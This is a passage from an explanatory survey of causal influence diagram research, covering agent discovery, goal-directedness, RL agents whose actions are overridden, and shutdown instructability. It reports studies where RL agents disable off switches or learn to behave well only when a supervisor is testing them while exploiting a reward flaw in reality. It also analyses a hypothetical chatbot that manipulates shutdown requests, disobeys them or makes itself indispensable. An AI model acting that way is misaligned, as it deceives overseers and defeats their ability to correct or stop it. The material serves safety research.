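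The remedy is to give the later decision a task of its own that depends on the earlier one. In terms of cards, the construction of van Merwijk and colleagues works like this:

1. Two cards lie face down, each red or black with equal probability.
2. At the first decision, the agent sees the coin and points to a card.
3. At the second decision, it sees the coin, which card it pointed to, and that card's colour. It then names one card and a colour.
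4. It earns one point if the colour is right for the card it named, and another if that card matches the coin, with heads for card 1 and tails for card 2.

An agent that sees the coin at the first decision points to the matching card and always earns 2. An agent that doesn't see it points to the wrong card half of the time. When that happens, its best response is to name the matching card and guess the colour, which earns 1.5 on average. Its overall average is 1.75, so seeing the coin at the first decision is worth 0.25.

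A path may run through many decisions, each of which needs such a task. The general proof arranges the tasks in a tree and copies variables so that the tasks don't interfere. It then solves the decisions from last to first, which requires sufficient recall.

### An agent that sends itself a message

In *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) study agents without sufficient recall. In their simplest example, the agent observes a fair coin flip $Z$ when making the first decision, $X$, but observes only $X$ when making the second, $X'$. The utility $Y$ is 1 if $X'$ matches $Z$ and 0 otherwise, so the arrows are $Z \to X \to X' \to Y$ and $Z \to Y$.

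The agent can use its first action as a message to itself. If $X$ copies the coin and $X'$ copies $X$, the agent earns 1 every time. If $X'$ can't see $X$, the agent can only guess and earns 0.5 on average. Remembering the first action therefore lets the agent earn 0.5 more on average. The theorem for graphs with sufficient recall doesn't cover this case, both because $X$ is a decision and because the graph lacks sufficient recall.

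The best second rule depends on the first. If $X$ reports the opposite of the coin, $X'$ should reverse that report. Optimising one rule at a time can therefore get stuck. If $X$ and $X'$ are both always "heads", the agent earns 0.5, and changing either rule alone doesn't help. Fixing the second rule at "always heads" would also make the coin seem to have no value for the first decision. According to *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams* (2026), one existing solver assumes perfect recall, and another may miss the best policy in some diagrams with limited memory.

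### Which observations a forgetful agent can drop

*Characterizing Optimal Mixed Policies* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2020) gives the most powerful known test for such graphs. The test relies on there always being a deterministic optimal policy. Under a deterministic policy, the values a decision observes determine the decision. For a set of variables $W$, let $\lceil W \rceil$ be the set obtained by starting with $W$ and repeatedly adding every decision whose observations are all already in the set, until no more can be added.

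Choose some decisions $\mathbf{X}$, the observations $\mathbf{C}$ they will keep, and a set $\mathbf{Z}$ that includes the observations they will drop. The test also allows a set $\mathbf{H}$ of hidden noise variables. It requires an ordering of $\mathbf{X}$, $\mathbf{C}$ and $\mathbf{Z}$ with three properties:

1. $Y \perp \Pi_{\mathbf{X}} \mid \lceil \mathbf{X} \cup \mathbf{C} \rceil$. Given the decisions and the kept observations, the rules behind the decisions carry no further information about the utility.
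2. Each kept observation is d-separated from $\mathbf{H}$, the earlier members of $\mathbf{Z}$ and the rules of earlier decisions, given $\lceil \cdot \rceil$ of the earlier decisions and kept observations.
3. Each decision comes after everything it observes and before everything it affects.

A further condition ensures that the agent can drop the observations in $\mathbf{Z}$ without lowering its best attainable utility. For each decision, we start with the set of observations it keeps. We then repeatedly add every decision whose observations are already in the set, and every member of $\mathbf{Z}$ that depends only on variables in the set and on $\mathbf{H}$. The final set must contain everything the decision originally observed.

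Suppose an agent sees the same throw of a die before each of two decisions, and earns 1 if it picks the same door both times. The die affects nothing else. The one-decision test can't rule out the die, since the throw may reveal the other decision. But the agent's average earnings over the six throws can't exceed its earnings for the best throw, so it can act as if that number had come up every time. In the message example, by contrast, the first condition fails because knowing $X'$ opens the path $\Pi_{X'} \to X' \leftarrow X \leftarrow Z \to Y$.

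Carey and colleagues prove that the first condition is necessary in the following sense. Suppose every decision can affect the utility, every observation passes the one-decision test, and the first condition fails for every observation even if the agent keeps all its other observations. Then each observation is valuable in some model with that graph. The assumptions cover the whole graph because a proof about one observation needs a model in which the agent benefits from passing the information on at later decisions.

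It is still unknown whether the second and third conditions and the further condition are necessary. This is hard to settle because a forgetful agent can encode information in its other actions. For one graph, Carey and colleagues built a model in which the agent could earn 10.99 with the observation and 10.95 without it. After they added two more decisions, the agent could earn the maximum of 11 without the observation. It made the two new actions agree or differ depending on the missing bit, then recovered the bit at a later decision by comparing them.

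Lee and Bareinboim found that controlling more variables can make the outcome worse, and they also extend this finding to agents that observe before they act. In their example, the agent wants $X_2$ to match a hidden coin. If left alone, $X_2$ follows the coin unless $X_1$ differs from an observed variable $C$. An agent that controls both $X_1$ and $X_2$ can earn at most 0.75, because it can't see the coin. If it sets $X_1$ equal to $C$ and leaves $X_2$ alone, it earns 1.

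Berker and colleagues define a measure of how much extra information can be worth. In October 2026 they proved that, for perfect recall, deciding whether this measure reaches a given threshold is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. Under standard assumptions, this is harder than the problem for perfect information, which is NP-complete. The result is for decision trees with known chance probabilities, so it doesn't show whether Lee and Bareinboim's graphical test is complete.

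### Joining periods together

If each action has its own node, a process that never ends needs an infinite diagram. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, instead describe a single period and connect it to the next. Their structural causal decision model extends a SCIM by allowing limits on the available actions, such as spending no more than one has, and open inputs, which have neither an equation nor a distribution.

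Two models can be joined if variables in the first supply open inputs of the second. The shared variables $\mathbf{B}$ are called the bridge. If $\mathbf{D}_2$ and $\mathbf{U}_2$ are the second model's decisions and utilities, we can solve the second model first whenever

$$\mathbf{B} \perp \mathbf{U}_2 \mid \mathbf{D}_2 \cup Pa(\mathbf{D}_2)$$

The solution gives each bridge state a value, which is then used as a payoff in the first model. With 1,000 policies in each model and ten bridge states, this takes about 11,000 evaluations instead of a million.

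In a simple two-period savings problem, the first period affects the second only through the money left over. But if people get used to a level of spending, their satisfaction in the second period also depends on what they spent in the first, so a model of the second decision must include first-period spending as well as the money left over.

A structural causal decision process repeats one such model. It specifies which variables at the end of a period become the next period's inputs, and which variable is the discount factor $\beta$, the weight on the next period's value. For the machine, the values without a final step satisfy

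$$v(s) = \max_a \left\{ r(s,a) + \beta\, E[v(s') \mid s, a] \right\}$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, a good machine is worth about 69.0 and a worn one 62.1. The agent always repairs a worn machine, since running it once more before repairing would be worth only 59.9. If $\beta$ is below 0.5, the agent does better to keep running the worn machine.

The discount factor can also have its own equation, as in economic models of households whose patience changes over time. A reward $t$ periods ahead then has weight $\beta_0 \beta_1 \cdots \beta_{t-1}$. Benthall and Lujan cite a result that the usual recursive method still works if $\beta$ sometimes exceeds 1, provided it is below 1 on average in the long run. Present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to the immediate future, is harder to accommodate because a plan that looks best today may not look best tomorrow. The agent's decisions then no longer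 all maximise the same sum.

The framework can also represent limited memory. The usual solution of a partially observed process assumes that the agent tracks everything its observations imply about the state. In Benthall and Lujan's framework, the agent can instead have a single bit of memory and choose what to store, or accurate memory can reduce its reward. However, their general recursive equation maximizes over actions separately for each state and random shock, as if the agent saw both before acting. An agent that sees less must use the same rule in all situations it can't tell apart, and without sufficient recall, solving backwards may fail as it does in the message example. Benthall and Lujan don't guarantee that such models can be solved efficiently.

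## How can an experiment show that a variable is a decision?

In the diagrams so far, the modeller chose which variables were decisions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to test that choice. The experimenter changes how the world responds to a system's behaviour, lets the system learn of the change, and checks whether it behaves differently.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, $D$. The floor is icy, so its position $X$ matches its choice with probability 0.75, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand one with probability 0.1. The utility $U$ is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Its chances of getting the cheese are

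$$\text{right: } 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70 \qquad \text{left: } 0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.30$$

so it goes right. Now suppose we move the cheese, so that it is on the left with probability 0.9. If the mouse knows about this, it goes left and still gets the cheese 70% of the time. If it doesn't know, it keeps going right and gets the cheese 30% of the time.

### Adding the rules to the graph

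The graph $D \to X \to U$ can't represent the difference between these two cases. A mechanised causal graph can, because it has an extra node for each variable that represents the rule determining it. Here these nodes are $\tilde D$, the mouse's decision rule; $\tilde X$, the chance of slipping; and $\tilde U$, where the cheese tends to be. The test for sufficient recall used nodes of this kind, written $\Pi^i$.

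Each rule node has an arrow to its own variable, and arrows can also run from one rule node to another. The mouse picks its decision rule based on where the cheese tends to be, so there is an arrow $\tilde U \to \tilde D$. Such arrows violate the assumption in ordinary causal models that changing one equation leaves the others unchanged.

Hammond and colleagues use these graphs to separate two kinds of intervention. A pre-policy intervention changes a rule node, and agents can take the change into account when choosing their policies. A post-policy intervention changes an ordinary variable after the policies are fixed. The two differ in what the agents know when they choose, regardless of the order of events in the world. This distinction also matters when somebody overrides an agent's action, because an agent that expects the override may choose a different policy.

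The difference between pre-policy and post-policy interventions is easier to picture if the mouse plays many rounds and can learn only from earlier ones. For a pre-policy intervention, we move the cheese in every round and wait until the mouse's behaviour settles. For a post-policy intervention, we move it in a single round after that, so the mouse has no chance to adapt.

### Rocks, thermostats and frozen policies

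Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. They intend this definition to capture Dennett's idea that reasons move an agent to act. For example, a firm sets its price to make a profit, and would change it if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe stops the water as well as one chosen for the purpose, but it is not an agent, because it wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider. Under an earlier definition by Orseau and colleagues, a system is an agent if an objective gives a compact description of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that this definition depends only on what the system actually does, so the rock may qualify as an agent. The definition is also hard to apply to a system that makes one yes-or-no choice,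 since the choice is already as short as any description of it.

A thermostat alone is not an agent, because one that was already built would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent.

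The same is true of most policies trained with reinforcement learning. Suppose we train a robot to walk towards a light and then freeze its policy. It will still turn left when the light is on the left, but this is the old rule applied to a new observation. If we swap its left and right motors, the rule stays the same and the robot walks away from the light. If we had swapped the motors before training, the robot would have learned a different rule, because training adapts the policy to what the actions do.

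This fits the use of influence diagrams to predict which policy training will produce. The goal-directedness in such a diagram comes largely from the training process. But some networks can learn from recent experience even with their weights frozen, so freezing the weights doesn't always determine whether a network's output is a decision.

### From experiments to a diagram

The discovery procedure turns the definition into a series of experiments. It starts with a list of variables and their rules and ends with a diagram that marks the decisions and utilities.

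1. Find the arrows. To test for an arrow from one node to another, hold all other variables and rules fixed, vary the first node and watch the second. If the second changes under any choice of the fixed values, draw the arrow.
2. Take each arrow between two rules, $\tilde W \to \tilde V$, and cut off the effects of $W$ by making its children ignore their parents. If $\tilde V$ still responds to $\tilde W$, then $W$ matters for its own sake and not just for what it leads to.
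3. Cut off the effects of $V$ in the same way. If $\tilde V$ now stops responding, it was adapting because of what $V$ brings about.
4. Label the arrow "terminal" if it passes both tests. Mark $V$ as a decision and $W$ as a utility.
5. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect their rules, directly or through other rules. Whatever is left is a chance variable.

The changes to the rules must all be pre-policy, because otherwise the agent could not respond to them. The experiments on the mouse have the following results.

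| Change the mouse knows about | Its choice | What we learn |
|---|---|---|
| The cheese moves to the left | right → left | $\tilde U \to \tilde D$ |
| The mouse now slips 75% of the time | right → left | $\tilde X \to \tilde D$ |
| The same slipping, but its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese | no change | position matters only as a means |
| The cheese moves, but the mouse's choice no longer affects its position | no change | the mouse adapts because of what its choice does |

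The arrow $\tilde U \to \tilde D$ is terminal. $U$ has no children, so there is nothing to cut off in step 2, and the last row of the table shows that the arrow passes step 3. The arrow $\tilde X \to \tilde D$ fails step 2. So $D$ is a decision, $U$ is a utility and $X$ is a chance variable, which matches the diagram we would have drawn by hand.

### What the procedure assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions:

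- Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, linked by directed paths from decisions to utilities, and no two agents' groups are connected.
- Agents respond optimally to every combination of changes to the rules.
- An agent with several equally good decision rules always picks the same one, so it never switches without a reason.
- Only decisions have rules that receive terminal arrows.
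- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way.

Kenton and colleagues consider the first assumption the most restrictive. It fails when a human and a robot share a utility, as in an assistance game, where the robot has to infer the human's preferences from their behaviour. The procedure then assigns all the decisions to one agent. The assumption also fails if Ann's decision affects only Bob's utility, while Bob's decision affects both his own utility and Ann's. With Bob's rule held fixed, Ann's decision doesn't affect her own utility, so the procedure classifies both as chance variables. She could still gain by adopting a rule that leads Bob to change his, but the second and third assumptions exclude such strategies.

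For trained systems, the second and fifth assumptions look harder to meet. The experimenter would have to retrain the system after every change, and training rarely finds the best policy. Some useful changes, such as making users' opinions independent of what they read, are impossible outside a simulator. Finding a decision requires weaker assumptions than recovering the whole diagram. It is enough for the model to include the utility, or a variable on a causal path to it, and for some available change to give the agent a reason and a chance to switch policy. But under these weaker assumptions, the procedure may also mark variables as decisions when they aren't.

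The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes, and different sets can reasonably give different answers. Kenton and colleagues describe a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the model, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If we leave out correctness instead, the thermometer becomes the utility, because the designer chose the blueprint to get that kind of thermometer.

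### An actor and its critic

The method can correct a mistake in a common type of reinforcement learning system, the actor-critic. The critic predicts the reward for each possible action, and the actor uses those predictions to choose one. The action changes the state, which determines the reward. The critic's utility is higher when its prediction for the chosen action is closer to the actual reward. The actor's utility is that prediction.

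One could draw the critic as the only agent and the actor as a chance variable. No path then leads from the critic's decision to its utility through the state or the reward, so the diagram admits no instrumental control incentive on either. Yet the system as a whole learns to influence the state to get reward. According to Kenton and colleagues, the researcher Paul Christiano raised this case in 2019 as a reason to doubt that the diagrams are reliable.

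The experiments show that the drawing is wrong because the system contains two agents with different utilities. The incentive test for a single agent therefore doesn't apply to it. Suppose action $a$ earns 1 and action $b$ earns 3. The critic learns to predict these rewards, and the actor picks $b$. If we change the actor's utility to minus the prediction, it switches to $a$. The actor's rule adapts to its action's consequences, so the actor is a decision maker too. If we swap the two rewards instead, the critic changes its predictions and the actor switches to $a$. But if we hold the critic's predictions fixed while swapping the rewards, the actor still picks $b$.

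Mechanised graphs also show the hidden influence in the recommender that predicts clicks from ordinary click records. The mechanised graph has an arrow from the rule for opinion to the rule for predicted clicks, and another from there to the decision rule, although the ordinary diagram looks safe. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical tests for incentives are reliable only if no rule except a decision rule responds to other rules. This condition applies to every incentive test in the earlier sections.

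### Several agents in one diagram

Hammond and colleagues call a causal diagram with several agents a causal game. Each decision and utility belongs to one agent, usually shown by colour. A solution is typically a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own. In the mechanised version, the agents' decision rules can form a cycle, because each agent's best rule depends on the others'. The framework also allows other principles of choice, and researchers have used mechanised graphs to compare decision theories.

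A game can have several equilibria, so a question about an intervention can have several answers. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, a worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. Going to university lowers a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2, and getting a job raises either's by 5. A firm decides whether to hire the worker, knowing only whether the worker has a degree. It gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker.

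Suppose a new law sends everyone to university. If the firm knows about the law when it sets its hiring rule, the law is a pre-policy intervention. A degree now carries no information about the worker. The firm's expected utility is 0.5 from hiring a graduate and −0.5 from rejecting one, so it hires them all. The worker's expected utility is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5.

If the law comes as a surprise after the firm has set its rule, the worker's average payoff depends on which equilibrium they were in. In some equilibria, nobody goes to university and the firm would reject any graduate who applied. The worker then pays for a degree, gets no job and ends up with −1.5. In others, the firm hires graduates and the worker gets 3.5, as before.

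### When a group counts as one agent

Kenton and colleagues suggested that one could also describe the actor and the critic as a single agent pursuing the reward, but didn't prove it. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives conditions under which such a description is correct.

They first define an individual agent as a variable whose rule is a rational response to some utility function, whatever rules the other variables follow. This makes every variable an agent, since any behaviour is optimal for a constant utility function. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other variables' rules.

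A simple model with one collective agent is then a valid summary of a detailed model if both give the same predictions under intervention:

$$P\big(\tau(V) \mid do(\tilde y)\big) = P^*\big(V^* \mid do(\omega(\tilde y))\big)$$

Here $\tilde y$ is a change to some rules in the detailed model, $\omega$ translates it into a change in the simple model, and $\tau$ translates the values of the detailed variables $V$ into those of the simple variables $V^*$. If we make the change in the detailed model and translate the resulting values with $\tau$, we must get the same distribution as if we translate the change with $\omega$ and make it in the simple model.

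Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the actor-critic system has such a summary, in which one agent chooses an action to maximise the reward. The simple diagram is action → state → reward, so it admits an instrumental control incentive on the state. This resolves Christiano's puzzle. The incentive belongs to the actor and critic as a pair, and applying the single-agent test to either one alone doesn't reveal it.

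Conversely, they prove that if the rules of a group's members never respond to anything, the group can't be a non-trivial agent in a simple model, provided that the simple model keeps different inputs to the group distinct and that every change to its rules corresponds to some change in the detailed model. Under these conditions, describing a pile of rocks differently can't make it an agent.

In practice a summary may be only roughly right. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their country should pollute. Each citizen benefits from pollution at home up to a point and suffers from the world total. The simple model treats each country as one agent with a utility of the same form,

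$$u_k = a_k p_k - b_k p_k^2 - c_k\,(p_1 + \dots + p_5)^2$$

where $p_k$ is the pollution of country $k$ and the sum in brackets is the world total. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and trained a neural network to translate these changes into changes in the countries' utilities. They then compared the simple model's predictions with a baseline that ignored the changes.

| Voting method | Error of the simple model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
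|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, where voters pay for their effect on others | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under the first two methods, a country behaves much like a single agent with stable interests. The third result is harder to interpret. The outcome depends on which citizen is drawn, so any single prediction will often be far off. The network may also have failed to find a translation that exists. The example assumes that the citizens play a Nash equilibrium, so we can learn little from it about real countries.

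### Measuring goal-directedness by degree

The discovery procedure gives a yes-or-no answer. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) prefer an answer that comes in degrees. They also object that Kenton and colleagues never say what makes a node a rule. If we draw the cheese's location as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes, and include no rule nodes, the procedure finds no agent, even though the causal structure is the same.

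Their alternative, maximum entropy goal-directedness, measures how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given utility. For a single decision it is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\, E_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(D \mid Pa^D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right]$$

where $\pi_\beta$ chooses each option $d$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta E[U \mid d,\, pa^D]}$. With $\beta = 0$ this is random choice, and a higher $\beta$ means more reliable pursuit of the utility. The second term is the log-probability that a random guess would give the observed choice.

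If a mouse sees the cheese and walks towards it 80% of the time, with a utility of 1 for getting it and −1 for missing it, the best fit is $\beta = \log 2$, which also predicts 80%. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so its score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always walks towards the cheese scores 0.69. One that always walks away also scores 0.69, because negative values of $\beta$ predict its behaviour perfectly.

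MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a 4 × 10 grid where an agent has to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. The agent scored 2.4 for the true reward when 10% of its moves were random, and 0.2 when 50% were. The researchers then made the task easier by enlarging the goal, using an optimal policy for each goal size. They also used a neural network to search for the utility function that best explained the agent's behaviour.

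| Length of the goal, in squares | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Many policies can reach a large goal, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The values in the right-hand column stay high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares explains this behavior better than the true reward does. The search can miss the best utility function, so the values in that column are lower bounds.

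MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through some earlier variables, its goal-directedness score is at least as high for some utility function over those variables as for any utility function over the outcome. An agent with a goal for next week should therefore also look goal-directed about what happens tomorrow.

The score depends heavily on the choice of variables. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some utility over its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be pointless. Measuring larger systems also requires compromises. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, had to change how they sampled policies beyond small decision processes, and they describe their approach as a general guideline.

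The two approaches give different answers about the rock and the frozen policy. If we treat the rock's size as a choice, the rock gets the maximum score for blocking the pipe, because it has the one size that works best. A frozen policy can score just as high, even if it would keep doing the same thing after its actions stopped working. MacDermott and colleagues suggest also computing the score after interventions, which might separate real goals from accidental fits, but they leave this to future work.

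## How does an agent behave when its actions can be overridden?

An override is an intervention on an agent's action by someone else, such as a supervisor who grabs the wheel of a self-driving car. Kenton and colleagues represent it with an extra chance variable, $X_t$, which is the action that actually happens. The agent's decision $D_t$ affects the next state only through $X_t$, and the rule for $X_t$ determines when the supervisor steps in. An agent that knows this rule before choosing its policy will usually do worse by ignoring it, so the mechanised graph has an arrow from the rule for $X_t$ to the agent's decision rule.

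Some learning algorithms ignore overrides even when their actions are overridden during training. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyzes which algorithms do this and why.

### Choosing an action and performing it

Langlois and Everitt add a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ to a Markov decision process and call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. The function gives the probability that the agent performs action $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. Without overrides, this is $\pi(a \mid s)$. The function can describe a broken motor and, because it depends on the whole policy, a supervisor who tries the policy out in a simulation before letting the agent act.

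In a made-up example, a delivery robot has two actions, "straight" and "turn". At the start, turning leads to a detour with a reward of 6. Going straight leads into a corridor, where going straight again earns a reward of 10 and turning earns 0. In the corridor, a supervisor changes "straight" to "turn" half the time.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward from performing $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it moves the estimate towards

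$$R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $R$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state and $\gamma$ the discount factor. When the supervisor makes the robot turn, the algorithm records a turn that earned 0, which doesn't count against going straight. Its estimates in the corridor are therefore 10 for "straight" and 0 for "turn". Without discounting, its estimates at the start are 10 for "straight" and 6 for "turn", so the robot enters the corridor every time and earns 5 on average.

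Sarsa, another standard algorithm, uses the value of the next action instead of the maximum. If this is the action the robot actually performs, the corridor is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the robot takes the detour and earns 6.

Q-learning fails to adapt because its formula assumes that the robot will perform the best action in the next state. If we record the action the robot chose instead of the one it performed, the supervisor becomes part of the environment. Choosing "straight" in the corridor is then worth 5, and Q-learning takes the detour too.

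### What each algorithm converges to

Sarsa has two versions in this setting. Empirical Sarsa uses the next action the agent performs, while virtual Sarsa draws one from the agent's own policy, whatever the supervisor does. Langlois and Everitt also consider evolution strategies, which try whole policies and keep those that receive the most reward.

| Algorithm | Policy it aims for | Overrides it tries to avoid |
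|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | best policy if there were no overrides | none |
| Virtual Sarsa | best policy if there were no overrides | none |
| Empirical Sarsa | best action now, given overrides later | later ones |
| Evolution strategies | best policy given all overrides | all |

The equations that the final estimates of Q-learning and virtual Sarsa must satisfy don't contain $P_A$, so they have the same solution as in the process without overrides. Langlois and Everitt prove that both algorithms converge to this solution if the agent performs every action in every state infinitely often. For virtual Sarsa, the policy must also gradually come to pick the action with the highest estimate. The proofs assume a separate table entry for each state and action, so they don't cover neural networks. Overrides can also prevent the agent from exploring enough. If the supervisor always blocks an action,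 the agent never learns its value, however often it tries.

Empirical Sarsa converges under similar conditions, but only if its equations have a solution. In a counterexample with three actions, action 1 earns 2 and ends the game, action 2 loses 2 and ends it, and action 3 earns 1 and lets the agent choose again. The supervisor changes action 3 to action 2, but only if the policy always picks action 3. As long as the policy sometimes picks action 1, action 3 looks best, so the agent should always pick it. Once it does, the override makes action 3 look worse than action 1, so no policy is stable.

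Langlois and Everitt use influence diagrams to distinguish two ways of avoiding overrides. An agent has an adversarial state incentive if it gains by steering towards states with fewer overrides, for example by disabling an off switch. It has an adversarial policy incentive if it gains by choosing a policy that doesn't trigger the override, for example one that looks harmless to an inspector. Evolution strategies can have both incentives, empirical Sarsa can have only the first, and Q-learning and virtual Sarsa have neither.

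### Experiments with a supervisor

In the main experiment, the agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, and gets the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. Completing the task earns a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns 1 more in either place. Before the agent does the real task, a supervisor simulates its policy and aborts the task if the simulated agent exploits the flaw. The agent receives a penalty of 3 if the task is aborted.

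Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the task.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | reality | completes | exploits | 2.7 |
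| (Honest policy, for comparison) | reality | completes | completes | 1.8 |

Evolution strategies found a policy that behaves well only when the supervisor is testing it. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are preferable despite their low reward, because they make the flaw in the reward function obvious.

Two small grid worlds show that an agent should not always ignore overrides. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to the goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but random moves then replace most of its actions. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. Designers can get the right behaviour in both cases by treating the supervisor's intervention as an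 override and the whisky's effect as part of the environment.

Virtual Sarsa behaves like Q-learning, even though it learns about the policy it is currently following and Q-learning doesn't. This is evidence against the suggestion by Jan Leike and colleagues, who designed the original grid worlds, that the difference in behavior between algorithms depends on whether they learn about their current policy.

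The theorems do not cover policy-gradient methods, which directly raise the probability of actions that turn out well. In one test, the agent chose among rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the override favoured actions that the agent's policy made unlikely. The average reward was 0.55 for evolution strategies, −0.46 for Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa, and −0.54 for REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) gives a partial analysis for overrides that depend only on the state. The policy gets no learning signal from overridden steps, so it can stay unreliable in the states where they occur.

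Overrides can also be unintentional. *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (2025) applies the model to language models that advise a group. A policy that would be optimal if everybody followed the advice exactly can be suboptimal when the group reinterprets a suggestion before acting on it.

### A request to shut down

Often a human can't override the system directly and has to ask it to stop. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a shutdown problem as a structural causal influence model with two decisions by the agent and a path

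$$D_1 \dashrightarrow H \dashrightarrow D_2 \dashrightarrow S \dashrightarrow U$$

The dashed arrows may run through other variables. $H=0$ is a request to shut down, and $S=0$ means that the system and any helpers it has created have shut down. $U$ is the human's utility, which may differ from what the agent maximises. The agent can influence the request through $D_1$ and responds to it through $D_2$.

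Their example is a chatbot whose user is equally likely to value the conversation ($L=1$) or not ($L=0$). Without manipulation, the user asks it to shut down exactly when $L=0$. If the chatbot manipulates the user, they ask it to shut down exactly when $L=1$. The user's utility is 1 for a conversation they value, −1 for one they don't, and 0 if the chatbot shuts down.

Carey and Everitt call a policy shutdown instructable if it has three properties:

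- Obedience: $P(S=0 \mid do(H=0)) = 1$. The system shuts down whenever the human asks it to.
- Vigilance: if $E[U \mid pa^H] < E[U_{S=0} \mid pa^H]$, then $H=0$. The human asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they know, it would be better for them.
- Caution: $E[U_{S=0}] \ge 0$. Shutting the system down doesn't leave the human worse off than a neutral level of 0.

They prove that the human's expected utility is then at least 0. If the human's information implies that a shutdown would be better, vigilance ensures that the human asks for one and obedience ensures that it happens, so the human gets the utility of a shutdown. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as a shutdown. On average, the human therefore does at least as well as if the system always shut down, and caution ensures that the expected utility of always shutting down is at least 0.

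If any of the three properties is missing, the guarantee can fail. The last row of this table adds a made-up variation in which the chatbot has taken over the user's only copy of their records. The user loses 1 if the chatbot keeps running and 5 if it is shut down.

| What the chatbot does | Missing property | User's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| doesn't manipulate, obeys | none | 0.5 |
| doesn't manipulate, does the opposite of what the user asks | obedience | −0.5 |
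| manipulates, obeys | vigilance | −0.5 |
| makes itself indispensable | caution | −1 |

In the last case, a vigilant user has no reason to ask for a shutdown, because shutting down would make things worse. The guarantee is also modest, because a useless system that always shuts down satisfies the definition if shutting it down is harmless.

A response incentive on the request doesn't provide this protection, since it means only that every optimal policy responds to the request in some way. Suppose a designer mistakenly rewards the chatbot for talking to users who want to leave and penalises it for talking to anyone else. If the chatbot can't manipulate users, its only optimal policy is to do the opposite of what they ask. This policy responds to the request, so the response incentive is present, but the user's expected utility is −0.5. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey,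 2024) concludes that safety may depend on the precise response. A response incentive also doesn't ensure that the request reflects what the user wants, or that the system's helpers stop too.

### If the human changes their mind

A chatbot that manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what they ask also gives the user a utility of 0.5, because the two reversals cancel out. Carey and Everitt call such a policy "shutdown aligned", meaning that it shuts down whenever the human's information implies that it should, whatever the human asks. A policy that is both shutdown aligned and cautious is also guaranteed an expected utility of at least 0.

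But the user isn't in control of this chatbot. If they notice the manipulation and start making honest requests, the chatbot still does the opposite, and the user's expected utility falls to −0.5. Carey and Everitt call a policy non-obstructive if, after changes to the human's values and behaviour, it does at least as well for the human as shutting down. These changes are post-policy interventions because the policy stays fixed.

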